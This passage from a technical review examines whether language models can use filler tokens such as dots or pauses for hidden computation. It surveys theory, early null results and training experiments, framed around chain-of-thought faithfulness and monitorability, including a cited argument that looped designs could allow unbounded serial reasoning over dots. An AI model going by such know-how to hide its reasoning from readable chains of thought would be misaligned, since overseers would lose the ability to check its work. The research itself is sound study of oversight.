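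These proofs also use far more filler than the experiments do. For a 100-token question, *n*² is 10,000 and *n*³ is a million. The silicon prompt has ten dots, and the filler that Greenblatt inserted for Claude Opus 4.5 was a count from 1 to 300. London and Kanade suggest that the need for so much filler helps to explain why early tests found no gain. But the theorems do not rule out a gain from ten dots, which might give the model a few more places to look up a fact or combine two numbers.

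### The dispute over serial depth

One writer in an online discussion of Pfau and colleagues' paper argued that people had overestimated what it implied about hidden reasoning. The writer said that filler makes a model's existing layers bigger, whereas chain-of-thought gives it more layers. Filler therefore can't help with a problem that needs more consecutive steps than the model's layers can perform, so the writer considered the paper evidence against long hidden reasoning.

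A commenter accepted the cap on serial depth but replied that extra width can save layers. Suppose a model has 60 layers and needs six for each step of a problem, so it can take ten steps. If filler let it split each step across many positions and finish in three layers, it could take 20. The model could then solve problems that seem to need more serial steps, although its longest chain of computation would still be 60 layers. This fails only when even the shallowest way to solve the problem needs more layers than the model has.

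A model can also shorten a chain of steps by computing the next step for every possible result of the current one. If the first step has only ten possible results, ten filler positions can each carry out the second step for one of them. Once the first step finishes, the model keeps the matching result and ignores the other nine. The number of positions needed grows tenfold with each further step, so covering three steps ahead would take 1,000.

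Many tasks that people do step by step are not inherently serial. Adding 16 numbers one at a time takes 15 additions in a row, but adding them in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on, takes four rounds. Adding long lists of numbers is in TC0, although Sachan listed it among the tasks that serial computation limits. Whether a task needs serial computation depends on the best available method, which may differ from the one people write down.

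Filler tokens can replace some of a transformer's depth but not all of it, at least for constant precision. London and Kanade prove that for any number of layers, there are problems that some deeper transformer with filler can solve but the shallower one cannot solve with any polynomial amount of filler.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a serial step. If a step is any operation on two numbers, then attention over more positions does take more steps, because adding up more values takes more rounds. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count in this way. They measure the longest chain of operations that a model can perform between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, with *T* tokens in the context, this is at most:

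11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*

Each doubling of the context adds 20 steps. Adding 300 filler tokens to a 100-token prompt doubles its length twice, which raises the limit from about 11,455 steps to 11,495, or by 0.35%. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, derive a similar formula for standard transformers. By their approximation, lengthening the context from one token to a billion would increase the serial depth of a model with a residual stream of 4,000 numbers by less than half. Filler therefore adds some serial depth on this definition, but far too little to explain a gain of several percentage points, so any substantial benefit has to come from width.

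Other designs can exceed the cap. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, which adds depth without adding parameters. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that looping and filler together can solve problems believed to lie outside TC0, including whether a path connects two points. The number of loops normally still limits the depth, but Baert (2026), in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability*, points out an exception. In some looped designs, an early loop at one token can read keys and values that a later loop stored at the previous token. Each new token then extends the chain of computation, so a row of dots could support serial reasoning of any length. Developers of closed models rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to tell whether their models work this way.

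### Spare positions in the question

The immediate-answer baseline also has spare token positions, because a model can start working on a question while it processes the prompt. For example, if a prompt lists Paris, Washington and London, followed by the question of which country the second city is in, the model can retrieve all three countries at the positions of the city names. It then only has to select the right one when it processes the question.

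Pfau and colleagues designed a second task to prevent this. In ordinary 2SUM, the model counts the pairs of inputs that sum to zero, which a transformer can do without filler. In their version, a shift alters every digit, and only the last token of the question identifies the shift. The model can't match pairs usefully until it reaches that token, and by then it has no input positions left to work in. Filler after the question provides more positions. Pfau and colleagues compare this to giving a model a long document and asking about it only at the end.

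How much useful computation filler adds therefore depends on where the key information appears, not just on the question's length. In "What is the atomic number of silicon plus 62?", the last number comes near the end. If the prompt continued with two sentences about how to format the answer, those sentences would supply 30 or 40 positions that can attend to both "silicon" and "62". Adding ten dots might then bring no gain, because the model already had as many positions as it could use. Long word problems are often similar, because the model can begin the calculation at the many words that follow the first numbers.

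### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

These constructions all show that a transformer with suitable weights could use filler, but not that training would produce those weights or that a given model is large enough. "Constant depth" means that the number of layers doesn't grow with the length of the input, but the number a problem requires could still be more than 61. London and Kanade's construction also encodes the circuit's wiring in the position signals, which no developer does in a general-purpose language model.

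Filler may also help a trained transformer with problems that, in theory, it could solve without filler. Pfau and colleagues cite a rough calculation that a transformer with 10 million parameters could solve 3SUM for up to 10,000 inputs without filler. Their own model had 34 million parameters, but without filler it did poorly on lists of only 12 inputs.

A model can learn little from ordinary training text about how to use the extra positions, because most written solutions are serial, with each line building on the one before. Pfau and colleagues point out that filler cannot reproduce this kind of reasoning, so a model would have to discover a parallel method from serial examples. A textbook that works through Euclid's algorithm, for example, shows a model how to find one remainder after another, but not how to test 128 divisors at once.

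A model may need to be taught what to compute at its filler positions. London and Kanade trained two-layer transformers to compute the parity of strings of 20 to 300 bits. When they trained the models only on the final answer, none did better than chance at any length, with or without filler. They then added hints during training. At each filler position, the model had to predict the output of one of the threshold gates described above, such as whether the string contained at least three 1s. The models with filler then learned parity. Models without filler received a different hint suited to their layout, the parity of the string so far, and their accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits.

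## The null results of 2022 and 2023

Three early tests of filler on large language models found almost no gain. Two were controls in papers about chain-of-thought, meant to separate the effect of the written reasoning's content from the effect of its length. The third, by Sachan, focused on filler itself and found one exception, OpenAI's GPT-4.

### One dot for each character of an equation

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) started the prompt with eight word problems solved with written-out reasoning. Very large models then reasoned in the same style and got many more problems right. To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, the researchers changed the text between the question and answer in the examples.

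In one version, the examples contained only the equation that solves the problem. In another, a row of dots replaced the equation, with one dot for each of its characters. For a problem in which a man has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, the equation is 5 + 2 * 3 = 11. It has 14 characters, counting spaces, so 14 dots would come before the answer. The researchers matched the dots to the equation to test whether chain-of-thought helps by letting a model spend more computation on harder problems.

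They ran most of these tests on LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and the robot-planning test on Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The first four rows are collections of math word problems, and they did not report an equation-only score for the other rows.

| Test | Immediate answer | Dots | Equation only | Chain-of-thought |
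|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5 | 6.4 | 5.4 | 14.3 |
| SVAMP | 29.5 | 28.0 | 35.1 | 36.7 |
| ASDiv | 40.1 | 39.4 | 45.9 | 46.6 |
| MAWPS | 43.2 | 41.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |
| Working out dates | 21.5 | 21.3 | – | 26.8 |
| Plausible sports sentences | 59.5 | 61.6 | – | 85.8 |
| Joining the last letters of two words | 5.8 | 7.2 | – | 77.5 |
| Tracking a coin | 49.0 | 50.7 | – | 99.6 |
| Robot planning (PaLM) | 80.8 | 74.2 | – | 91.7 |

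With dots, accuracy rose on three of the nine tests, by at most 2.1 points. The largest change was a 6.6-point fall in robot planning, but that test has only 120 questions, so this is about eight answers. The researchers also tried dots with PaLM on GSM8K. They published that result only as a bar in a chart and described it as about the same as the baseline.

The dots and the equations are equally long in characters, so comparing them separates the effect of content from the effect of length. The equations beat the dots by 6.5 to 8.8 points on SVAMP, ASDiv and MAWPS. Neither helped on GSM8K. Wei and colleagues think GSM8K's questions are too complicated for the model to turn into an equation in one step.

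The researchers concluded that extra computation by itself does not explain why chain-of-thought works, and the scores support this well. The four mathematics collections have between 1,000 and about 2,100 problems each, and the researchers averaged scores over five orderings of the solved examples. Even a cautious calculation, which treats the two scores as coming from separate samples, makes a true gain from filler of more than about 2.5 points unlikely for LaMDA on any of the collections.

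It is much less clear how far this carries over to other models and other filler. LaMDA was a weak model by later standards. When answering immediately, it got 73% of the single-operation problems in MAWPS right, but only 8% of those that take several operations. The filler was also short. A 14-character equation gives 14 dots, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, may have merged several dots into one token, leaving the model with only a handful of extra positions.

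LaMDA also had to write the dots itself, and their number depended on the question. To copy the pattern in the examples, it would have had to determine the length of the equation before writing it, which is a difficult task on top of the word problem. The number of dots also carried some information about the problem, so they were not strictly filler. That would have been a reason to doubt a gain in accuracy if there had been one. Since accuracy did not go up, the bigger concern is that the extra task could have hidden a small benefit.

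### Dots in place of sampled reasoning

Lanham and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it describes the process that leads to the answer. The reasoning could be unfaithful if the model does useful work at the positions of the written words that the words don't reveal. In that case, rows of dots would also help the model. The researchers describe their test as an extension of the one by Wei and colleagues, with more tasks and varying amounts of filler.

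"Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning" (2023) tested an assistant model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions on which reasoning was expected to help. ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA contain school science questions. AQuA contains algebra word problems, and LogiQA contains logic questions from China's civil service exam. In HellaSwag the model picks the best continuation of a text. MMLU is a general exam, and TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.

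For each question, the researchers sampled 100 chains of thought, most of them three to six sentences long. They replaced the reasoning with copies of one token, a space followed by three full stops. They started with no copies and added five at a time until the filler was as long as the longest of the 100 chains. At each length, they recorded the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters.

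Accuracy did not increase on any task. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, it fell slightly as the rows of filler tokens got longer. The researchers suggested this may have happened because the model had not seen such sequences in training. They took the results as evidence that models do not use extra computation alone for helpful but unstated reasoning.

That is a broad conclusion to draw from these tasks, because even real reasoning did little for the model on most of them:

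| Task | Immediate answer (%) | Chain-of-thought (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 28 | 43 | +15.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 59 | 63 | +4.4 |
| MMLU | 68 | 71 | +3.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 82 | 84 | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 88 | 90 | +2.3 |
| LogiQA | 42 | 43 | +1.0 |
| ARC Easy | 96 | 96 | +0.8 |
| HellaSwag | 71 | 66 | −4.7 |

Chain-of-thought added 15.3 points on AQuA and less than 5 on every other task. The model already got 96% right on ARC Easy, so no method could have added more than 4 points there. In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers cut the reasoning off at various points and asked for the answer. The full reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the two ARC sets and OpenBookQA, compared with more than 60% on AQuA.

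Filler tokens could help more than chain-of-thought does, because a task might benefit from parallel computation even if the model's written steps do not help. LogiQA left room for such a gain, since the model got more than half the questions wrong. But if a model can write several sentences of relevant reasoning and do no better, it probably lacks the knowledge or misreads the question, and filler tokens would not fix either problem.

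That leaves AQuA as the only task where the test had a good chance of detecting a benefit from filler tokens. The model's immediate answers were only 8 points better than guessing among five options, and reasoning helped a lot, so the null result there is evidence against such a benefit. However, the version that Wei and colleagues used has only 254 questions, too few to reliably detect a gain of 3 or 4 points.

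The layout of the prompt may also have narrowed the difference between filler and no filler. The answer options came after the question, so the model could already work on the question at every token of the options. After the place for the reasoning or the dots, the prompt continued with a new request, "Given all of the above, what's the single, most likely answer?", and the opening words of the reply. Together with the phrase "Let's think step by step" before the reasoning, this fixed text gave the model roughly 30 spare positions after the question, even without any dots.

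The prompt also did nothing to prepare the model for dots. The published version, which has ordinary reasoning in place of the dots, includes no solved examples. With dots, the prompt would read oddly, because the instruction to think step by step would be followed by a long row of full stops and then a request to answer in light of "all of the above".

### Counting before the answer

Sachan took the idea from Lanham's negative results and tried it on more models while working at Redwood Research. A commenter on the post knew of at least five other people who had independently come up with filler experiments.

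The first set of experiments used four kinds of mathematics problem: GSM8K word problems, finding the next term of a quadratic sequence, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and adding 10 to 15 numbers between −30 and 30. GPT-4 was tested on all four, and GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on some. The models wrote the filler, either counting to a given number or reciting the alphabet up to a given letter. Sachan preferred this to inserting the filler because it looks more like chain-of-thought.

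GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not benefit from the filler. Sachan left their scores out of the post, partly because both models often made mistakes in the filler. This null result is hard to interpret because a model that miscounts on the way to 20 may be using too much of its computation on the filler to benefit from it. Without the scores, readers also cannot tell whether the effect was close to zero or the measurements were too noisy to detect one.

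GPT-4 gained about 10 percentage points on GSM8K. It showed no improvement on quadratic sequences, and its scores on greatest common divisors varied without a clear trend. Sachan describes the addition results as noisy in one place and as a weak improvement in another. Very short filler gave erratic scores on several tasks, and Sachan guessed that asking a model to recite the first two letters of the alphabet confuses it more than asking it to recite the whole alphabet.

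The gain on GSM8K surprised Sachan, who ran McNemar's test on the paired answers and found strong statistical significance. A second run with a slightly different prompt produced a similar result, so chance is unlikely to explain the gain.

In the second set of experiments, Sachan tested the GPT-3 family, which comes in several sizes, hoping to see the effect of filler change with size. Sachan used 13 tasks from Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult and mostly multi-step problems, and measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer. Filler helped none of the models. Sachan later thought the choice of tasks had probably been a mistake, because most of Big-Bench Hard needs serial computation.

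### Why only GPT-4, and why only GSM8K?

The gain does not fit Sachan's own account, in which filler can help with problems that have a parallel method. GPT-4 gained 10 points on school word problems, which Sachan listed as serial tasks. The results showed no trend for the greatest common divisor, Sachan's model case of a problem with a parallel method.

Commenters on the post proposed several explanations. One suggested that reinforcement learning from human feedback may have made GPT-4 worse at mathematics than it was after pretraining. Rows of filler rarely appear in that later stage of training, so they might push the model back towards its earlier, better behaviour. On this account, GPT-3 shows no gain because it is too weak for the difference to matter, and Claude shows none because Anthropic trained it with feedback from an AI instead.

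Sachan doubted that filler would bring a model closer to pretraining in particular, because filler is unusual in both stages of training. GPT-3.5 also went through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Sachan considered basically the same as Claude's training, and neither model gained from filler. The commenter replied that the two kinds of training have visibly different effects, since ChatGPT kept rhyming when asked for a poem without rhymes and Claude did not. When the commenter put about 30 lines of the letter "a" before the request in a quick trial with GPT-3.5, four of five poems did not rhyme, compared with one of six without the letters. Another commenter noted that, according to OpenAI's report, GPT-4's score on a calculus exam dropped 9 points between pretraining and the finished model, although its average over all exams hardly changed. None of this bears directly on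 GSM8K, but it makes the idea less far-fetched.

The same commenter also suggested that strange input might lead GPT-4 to use more capable subnetworks than it uses for ordinary questions. Many people believed that GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, a model in which a small routing network sends each token through only a few of many subnetworks. Sachan would have been surprised if training had left the routing so inefficient on normal mathematics problems that a bit of counting could add 10 points.

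One commenter proposed a simpler explanation, that GPT-4 might be just large enough to have learned some way of using filler during pretraining, much as chain-of-thought helps only models above a certain scale. The objection was that Claude 2 was nearly as capable as GPT-4, so the threshold would have to fall in a narrow gap between them. The commenter replied that every hypothesis had to explain why only one model benefited from filler.

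These proposals differ in whether the model uses the filler positions at all. Placing filler before the question would have helped distinguish them, but Sachan placed it only after the question and did not consider the other order until a commenter asked about it.

The gain on GSM8K may also have a more ordinary explanation. GPT-4 wrote its own filler, and models that do this sometimes slip into reasoning. The GSM8K instructions forbade intermediate steps, but the post doesn't report how many outputs contained them. As a hypothetical example, if GPT-4 got 40% of the problems right immediately and 90% with reasoning, then reasoning in a fifth of the outputs would raise its score by 10 points, assuming the scoring counted those outputs. The effect would be largest on problems where written steps help most, which would fit a gain on GSM8K and little elsewhere.

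The commenter who asked about feedback training also noted that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on GSM8K. Changing the prompt could affect GPT-4's performance on familiar problems differently than on new ones.

Greenblatt, who had helped run some of Sachan's initial experiments, tested GPT-4 again in 2025 on other problems and inserted the filler instead of asking the model to produce it. On 907 competition problems, GPT-4 scored 16.6% with immediate answers and 16.9% after a count to 300. On generated arithmetic, it scored 10.5% with immediate answers and 10.3% after a count to 100. Neither difference is close to significant, and the paired test on the competition problems makes a true gain of more than about 3 percentage points unlikely. GPT-3.5 did not improve either.

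A general ability to use filler, worth 10 points on mathematics, should have shown up in that test. The earlier gain may still have been real on GSM8K, which Greenblatt did not use. But it more likely came from something about those problems, or from letting the model write the filler, than from GPT-4 being able to use filler on mathematics in general.

Later accounts omitted this exception. In 2024 Pfau and colleagues cited Sachan's finding that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 do no better with filler, but did not mention GPT-4's gain. Greenblatt summarizes the earlier work by saying that models released before 2024 could not use filler without special training. Brauer and colleagues say the test by Lanham and colleagues suggested that off-the-shelf models do not use filler at all.

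### Explanations the results left open

There are at least five possible explanations for a score that stays flat when a researcher adds filler, and they predict different results from further experiments.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The architecture cannot use filler | No prompt, training or increase in size produces a gain |
| The tasks are serial | The same model gains on tasks that have a parallel method |
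| The model never learned a procedure for using filler | No prompt produces a gain, but training on a suitable procedure does |
| The model has a procedure that the prompt does not trigger | Other filler, instructions or solved examples produce a gain with the same weights |
| The test was too weak | The same model and filler show a gain with more questions, or with questions that leave more room for one |

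Theoretical results show that transformers with suitable weights can use filler, so the architecture itself does not prevent it. In 2023 it was still possible that ordinary training never produces such weights, however large the model. Pfau and colleagues observed that results from the models of that time could not show whether gains would appear at a larger scale, and no number of further failures in small models would have settled the question. One well-controlled gain in a large model that nobody had trained on filler would be enough to refute the claim, which is why GPT-4 seemed so important. Later models did show gains.

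The serial explanation is plausible for Big-Bench Hard and for long word problems, but it fits some of the other null results badly. Two of Wei and colleagues' tests need almost no serial computation. To join the last letters of "Lady" and "Gaga", a model can look up each letter separately and then write "ya". In the coin test, two people each may flip a coin, and the model must decide whether the coin is still heads up. The answer is the parity of two bits, which takes very few layers to compute once the model has worked out who flipped. LaMDA scored 6% on the letters and no better than chance on the coin, and dots changed neither score by more than 2 points. With chain-of-thought it scored 78% and nearly 100%, so it could find the letters and follow the flips.

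LaMDA could do the individual steps of the coin task but failed to combine them without writing them down. A lack of layers cannot explain this, and a lack of token positions probably doesn't either. The failure suggests that LaMDA had no procedure for doing this, or that the prompt didn't trigger one.

Weak testing explains some of the nulls better than others. It fits the experiment by Lanham and colleagues, where filler had little room to improve results on seven of the eight tasks. It doesn't fit the LaMDA results well, because the collections of mathematics problems were large, as were Greenblatt's later tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. However, these models scored only 7% to 17% on the problems when answering immediately, so the tests could have missed an ability that helps only on easier questions.

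It is much harder to tell whether a model lacks a procedure or has one it doesn't use. Pfau and colleagues favoured the view that the models had never learned one, and expected the language models of the time to benefit from filler if trained on demonstrations of parallel methods. If they were right, gains from filler should depend more on what a model was trained to do than on its parameter count, and rewording the prompt should not help.

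Sachan thought the choice of filler might explain some of the failure. Polite openings such as "sure, happy to help" often come between a question and an answer in real text, so models may have learned to use those positions in a way they never learned to use dots. Sachan expected such openings to help at least a little, although a few trials had found no strong effect. Baherwani and colleagues later tested Qwen3-235B on multiplication. The kinds of filler that lowered its scores most when the prompt had no solved examples raised them most when it had five or ten. Lanham and colleagues' prompt had no examples with dots, so a different prompt might have produced a gain. LaMDA's prompt had eight and Sachan's had three, so the prompt could explain those null results only if the examples were too few or of the wrong kind.

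Failed prompts cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, because another prompt might work. Training gives more information if researchers look at how much of it the model needs. If brief fine-tuning on examples with dots is enough, and the gain extends to other tasks, the model probably already had most of the procedure. If the model needs many examples that spell out what to compute at each dot, and then improves only on that task, the training probably taught it something new.

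## Attempts to train models to use filler

If early models failed to benefit from filler only because they hadn't been trained to use it, suitable training should help them benefit from it. Researchers have tried this on models with 34 million to 235 billion parameters. It worked when the training included examples of what to compute at the extra positions, or when it included pauses from the start. It mostly failed when the training provided only filler and correct answers.

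### Teaching a small model 3SUM

Pfau and colleagues trained models on 3SUM, in which the model decides whether any three inputs in a list sum to zero in every digit place. Take the list A = 15, B = 75, C = 22, D = 13. The answer is "true" because of B, C and D. Their first digits add up to 10 and so do their second digits, which leaves 0 in both places. A model can find this by adding every pair and checking whether the list contains the input that would cancel the sum:

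| Pair | Sum | Input needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | 20 | no |
| A and C | 37 | 73 | no |
| A and D | 28 | 82 | no |
| B and C | 97 | 13 | yes, D |
| B and D | 88 | 22 | yes, C |
| C and D | 35 | 75 | yes, B |

Each row can have its own dot, because none needs the result of another.

The researchers used a scaled-down version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, with 34 million parameters, four layers and random starting weights. They trained it on 10 million problems. Half had the pair sums written between question and answer as chain-of-thought, and the other half had dots there instead. Tested with dots only, the model got 100% right on lists of 12 three-digit inputs. Models trained to answer immediately got 66%, which is close to guessing on this data, even though they went through the training set 25 times instead of five. Both kinds of model learned the task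 on lists of six inputs, so the dots mattered only when the problem was too big to solve using the question's own token positions.

To check that the model was using the dots for computation, Pfau and colleagues froze a trained model and retrained only its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. In the same test on one-digit inputs, a version the network can learn without filler, 2% of the dots were enough for a perfect score.

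The set-up was easier than what language models face in practice, because each input arrived as a single vector with a position label, so the model didn't have to assemble numbers from text. The researchers also report each run's best score during training instead of its last. Neither choice could plausibly produce a 34-point gap.

On the second task, a version of 2SUM with shifted digits, accuracy was 93.6% with filler, 95.1% with chain-of-thought and 78.7% with immediate answers. But the "filler" in that task repeated the inputs from the question with dots in between, so it carried information about the question, which makes 3SUM the cleaner test of filler.

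### Steps that dots can replace

Pfau and colleagues then removed the written pair sums from the training data, leaving only dots and answers. On lists of 14 inputs, accuracy plateaued at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without filler. The frozen model in the test above had learned to solve problems of this size from the mixed data. So some setting of this network's weights solves the task with dots, but training on only dots and answers didn't find it. This is the clearest case on record of a model failing to learn to use filler despite having the capacity to do so.

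Pfau and colleagues also tried a chain-of-thought closer to how a person would reason. For the list above, the model first searches for three inputs whose first digits cancel. A, B and C do (1 + 7 + 2 = 10), so it copies out 15, 75 and 22 and adds the second digits, which leaves 2, so that triple fails. The next triple whose first digits cancel is B, C and D, and its second digits cancel too, so the answer is "true". They call this instance-adaptive because what the model writes next depends on what it has just found.

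When they mixed these chains with dots, eight of nine runs did no better with dots than models without filler. The ninth, on lists of ten inputs, scored above 95%. It still scored 93% with a tenth of its dots, so it had mostly learned to do without them.

The difference probably comes from what each written token is computed from. To predict "97" for B and C, the model looks up two inputs in the question and adds them. It needs none of the sums it wrote earlier, so the same procedure still works when dots replace those sums. In the instance-adaptive chain, the model learns to use its own previous results, which are missing when the chain is replaced with dots.

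### From written steps to padding

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, replaced the written steps gradually instead of all at once. Their task was a harder form of parity. The model receives a string of bits and must determine whether a certain subset contains an odd number of 1s, without being told which bits are in the subset.

In their experiment the string had 30 bits, 16 of which determined the answer. The chain-of-thought combines these 16 in pairs, giving eight results, then four, then two, then the answer. The researchers first trained a four-layer model with all of these steps visible. They then replaced the first eight results with zeros and trained the model again, and did the same with the next four and then the last two. The model's error jumped after each change and quickly fell back. Once all the intermediate results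 were zeros, the model got 100% of validation problems right. Each layer now did one round of combining, with the results held side by side at the positions of the zeros.

Huang and colleagues also prove that with this curriculum, the number of examples the model needs grows only polynomially with the length of the string. Without intermediate steps, no method that learns from slightly imprecise gradients can do noticeably better than chance with polynomially many examples and updates. This difficulty is specific to parity, where a model that has found 15 of the 16 bits is still right only half the time, so training gets no signal from partial progress. London and Kanade's models had faced the same problem, and learned parity over filler only when they got hints about what to compute at each position.

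The proof covers a heavily simplified transformer. The researchers fixed in advance which positions each layer updates and which earlier positions it may attend to. They also supplied the function that combines two bits and rounded the weights to whole numbers after every update. The model only had to learn which bits to combine. The result shows that a curriculum can move written steps into padding, but a general-purpose language model would have to learn much more.

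Some evidence suggests that gradual removal also works on ordinary problems. Baherwani and colleagues cite 2024 experiments in which Deng and colleagues gradually removed written steps during fine-tuning, after which their model solved more than half of the GSM8K word problems with no visible reasoning. That method doesn't replace the deleted steps with filler, so the model had to fit the work into its layers and the positions of the question. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) instead describes training a model to reason in abstract tokens that mean nothing to a human reader. Unlike dots, these tokens can carry results from one step to the next because the model chooses them itself.

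### Why dots learn so little from ordinary training

In ordinary training, the most direct signal at each position comes from predicting the next token. In the text "7 times 8 is 56", this signal strongly trains the model to compute 56 at the word "is". In a row of dots, the next token is another dot, which is trivial to predict, so the signal doesn't train the model to work on the question. Any signal to compute something useful at a dot has to come from predicting the answer and pass back through attention.

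That pressure is weak at the start. A list of 14 inputs has 91 pairs. Suppose one dot happens to learn to handle one pair correctly. If a list has a single solution, that solution contains three of the 91 pairs, so the dot helps on about 3% of such lists. Even then, it helps only if the answer position has learned to read that dot, and training doesn't encourage this until the dot holds useful information. Writing out the pair sums avoids this problem because the model receives a separate correction for every pair.

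Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, measured how much the next token dominates what a position stores. They fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on 3,000 synthetic mathematics problems, and in half of the runs they put a special pause token after each step of the written reasoning. The full stop at the end of a step normally has to predict the first word of the next step, but with a pause token in between it no longer does. They then trained a simple classifier to read the step's numerical result from the vector at the full stop. The classifier succeeded 28% of the time after training with pauses and 13% after ordinary fine-tuning. It had succeeded 18% of the time before any fine-tuning, so ordinary fine-tuning made the result harder to read from the full stop.

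Rows of dots are also rare in ordinary text, and where they do occur, such as in a table of contents, there is little to compute.

### Pause tokens from the beginning

Before any of this work, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) had tried the most direct remedy, putting filler into pretraining, in *Think before you speak*. They added one new token to the vocabulary, a pause with its own learned vector. During pretraining, they inserted pauses at random positions to fill a tenth of each 2,048-token sequence, and did not train the model to predict them. During fine-tuning and testing, they put 10 or 50 pauses between the question and the answer.

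They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, once with pauses and once without, and fine-tuned each on nine tasks. The table gives the scores on each task's own measure, averaged over five fine-tuning runs. For fine-tuning with pauses, the table shows the score for the better of the two pause lengths.

| Task | No pauses | Fine-tuning only | Pretraining only | Both |
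|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 36.4 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 55.9 |
| CommonSenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 27.7 | 34.8 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.4 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 26.9 |
| Web Questions (facts) | 13.7 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| CoQA (questions on a text) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K | 7.5 | 6.9 | 7.7 | 8.5 |
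| PhysicalIQA | 73.3 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| HellaSwag | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.8 |

The researchers also tried adding filler only at test time, placing 10 or 50 full stops after the question for models that had never trained with pauses. They reported no gain, in line with Lanham and colleagues' results, and published the scores as a chart.

With pauses in both stages, scores rose on eight of the nine tasks, though only slightly on several. The gain on GSM8K was 1 point, about as much as the five runs with pauses varied. The gain on SQuAD was 19.5 points, far more than the 1 to 2.5 points by which the runs varied.

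Most of the gain depends on having the pauses at test time. When the model pretrained with pauses is fine-tuned and tested without them (the "pretraining only" column), it beats the ordinary model by only 2 points on SQuAD. Each column is based on a single pretrained model, but this small difference suggests that most of the gain isn't due to the model with pauses happening to come out better.

Goyal and colleagues compare two separately trained models, whereas the prompting studies compare one model with and without filler. Using separate models made sense because a model trained with pauses in both stages of training became drastically less accurate when the pauses were removed. Any gain from filler measured within that model would mostly reflect this loss of accuracy.

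Their test of pauses placed before the question also needs careful interpretation. It scored 44.0 on SQuAD, below the 55.9 for pauses after the question but well above 36.4. Unlike ordinary language models, these models let every position in the prompt attend to every other, including later ones, so the early pauses could probably also incorporate information from the question.

The researchers expected a smaller model to benefit more, since it has less capacity. Their 130-million-parameter model instead improved on six tasks, but not on SQuAD. They suggest that a small network may not have room for enough different computations to fill the extra positions.

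Fine-tuning a standard pretrained model with pauses, the experiment most relevant to off-the-shelf models, helped little. Goyal and colleagues conjecture that standard pretraining biases a model towards being "quick", so that it computes at the positions it is used to instead of spreading the computation over new ones. Later work on pauses, such as *Catch Your Breath* (2025), cites these results as showing consistent benefits only when both pretraining and fine-tuning include pauses.

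### Higher scores without extra computation

Training with pauses can also improve a model for reasons unrelated to computation at the pauses. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned released Qwen3 and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on mathematics and code. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, they compared the same number of pauses in several places. The average on five mathematics tests was 51.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, 50.5% with pauses between the prompt and the response, where filler normally goes, and 53.9% with pauses at the ends of reasoning steps. The corresponding averages on code were 65.2%, 66.6% and 67.7%.

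These scores show that a released model gains little from training with pauses after the prompt, which fits what Goyal and colleagues found. They don't compare filler with an immediate answer, because the training responses contained written solutions.

Kim and colleagues attribute the benefit of pauses at step boundaries to their effect on training. Fine-tuning on new material tends to overwrite what a model already knew, and pauses seem to reduce this. In a small synthetic test, they trained a model on one set of number sequences and then on another. Its loss (prediction error) on the first set rose to about 6 when the second stage was ordinary training and to about 1.5 when that stage included pauses. Both versions learned the second set equally well.

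In the reinforcement learning runs, the models wrote their solutions without any pauses, and the researchers inserted pauses only when they computed the update to the weights. Average accuracy was still 1.3 points higher for one model and 0.4 points higher for the other than with standard reinforcement learning. The models had no extra positions when they solved the problems, so extra computation can't have caused these gains. A better score after training with filler therefore isn't enough to show that the model uses the filler. Training alone doesn't explain the SQuAD gain in the earlier study, though, because that gain disappeared without pauses at test time.

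### Doubling every token

In January 2026, a writer on an online forum tried to give released base models (models that have had only pretraining) more computation before each prediction. The filler was a copy of each token, which added a position but no information. "The quick brown" became "The The quick quick brown brown", and the model had to predict only the real tokens.

The measure was bits per character. For a text of *C* characters, it is

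−(1/*C*) × Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*-th real token. A five-letter word to which the model gave a probability of one quarter costs 2 bits, or 0.4 bits per character. Lower is better, and the measure allows comparison between models that cut text into tokens differently.

With no fine-tuning, the doubled text made the models much worse. This isn't surprising, because a model that has learned to look one token back, for example, now finds a copy of the token it is already on. The writer then fine-tuned four models, two small and two larger, on doubled text from SlimPajama, a public collection similar to pretraining data. As a control, the writer also fine-tuned each model on the same text without the copies. The control runs didn't change the score, so the choice of text can't explain any change after training on doubled text.

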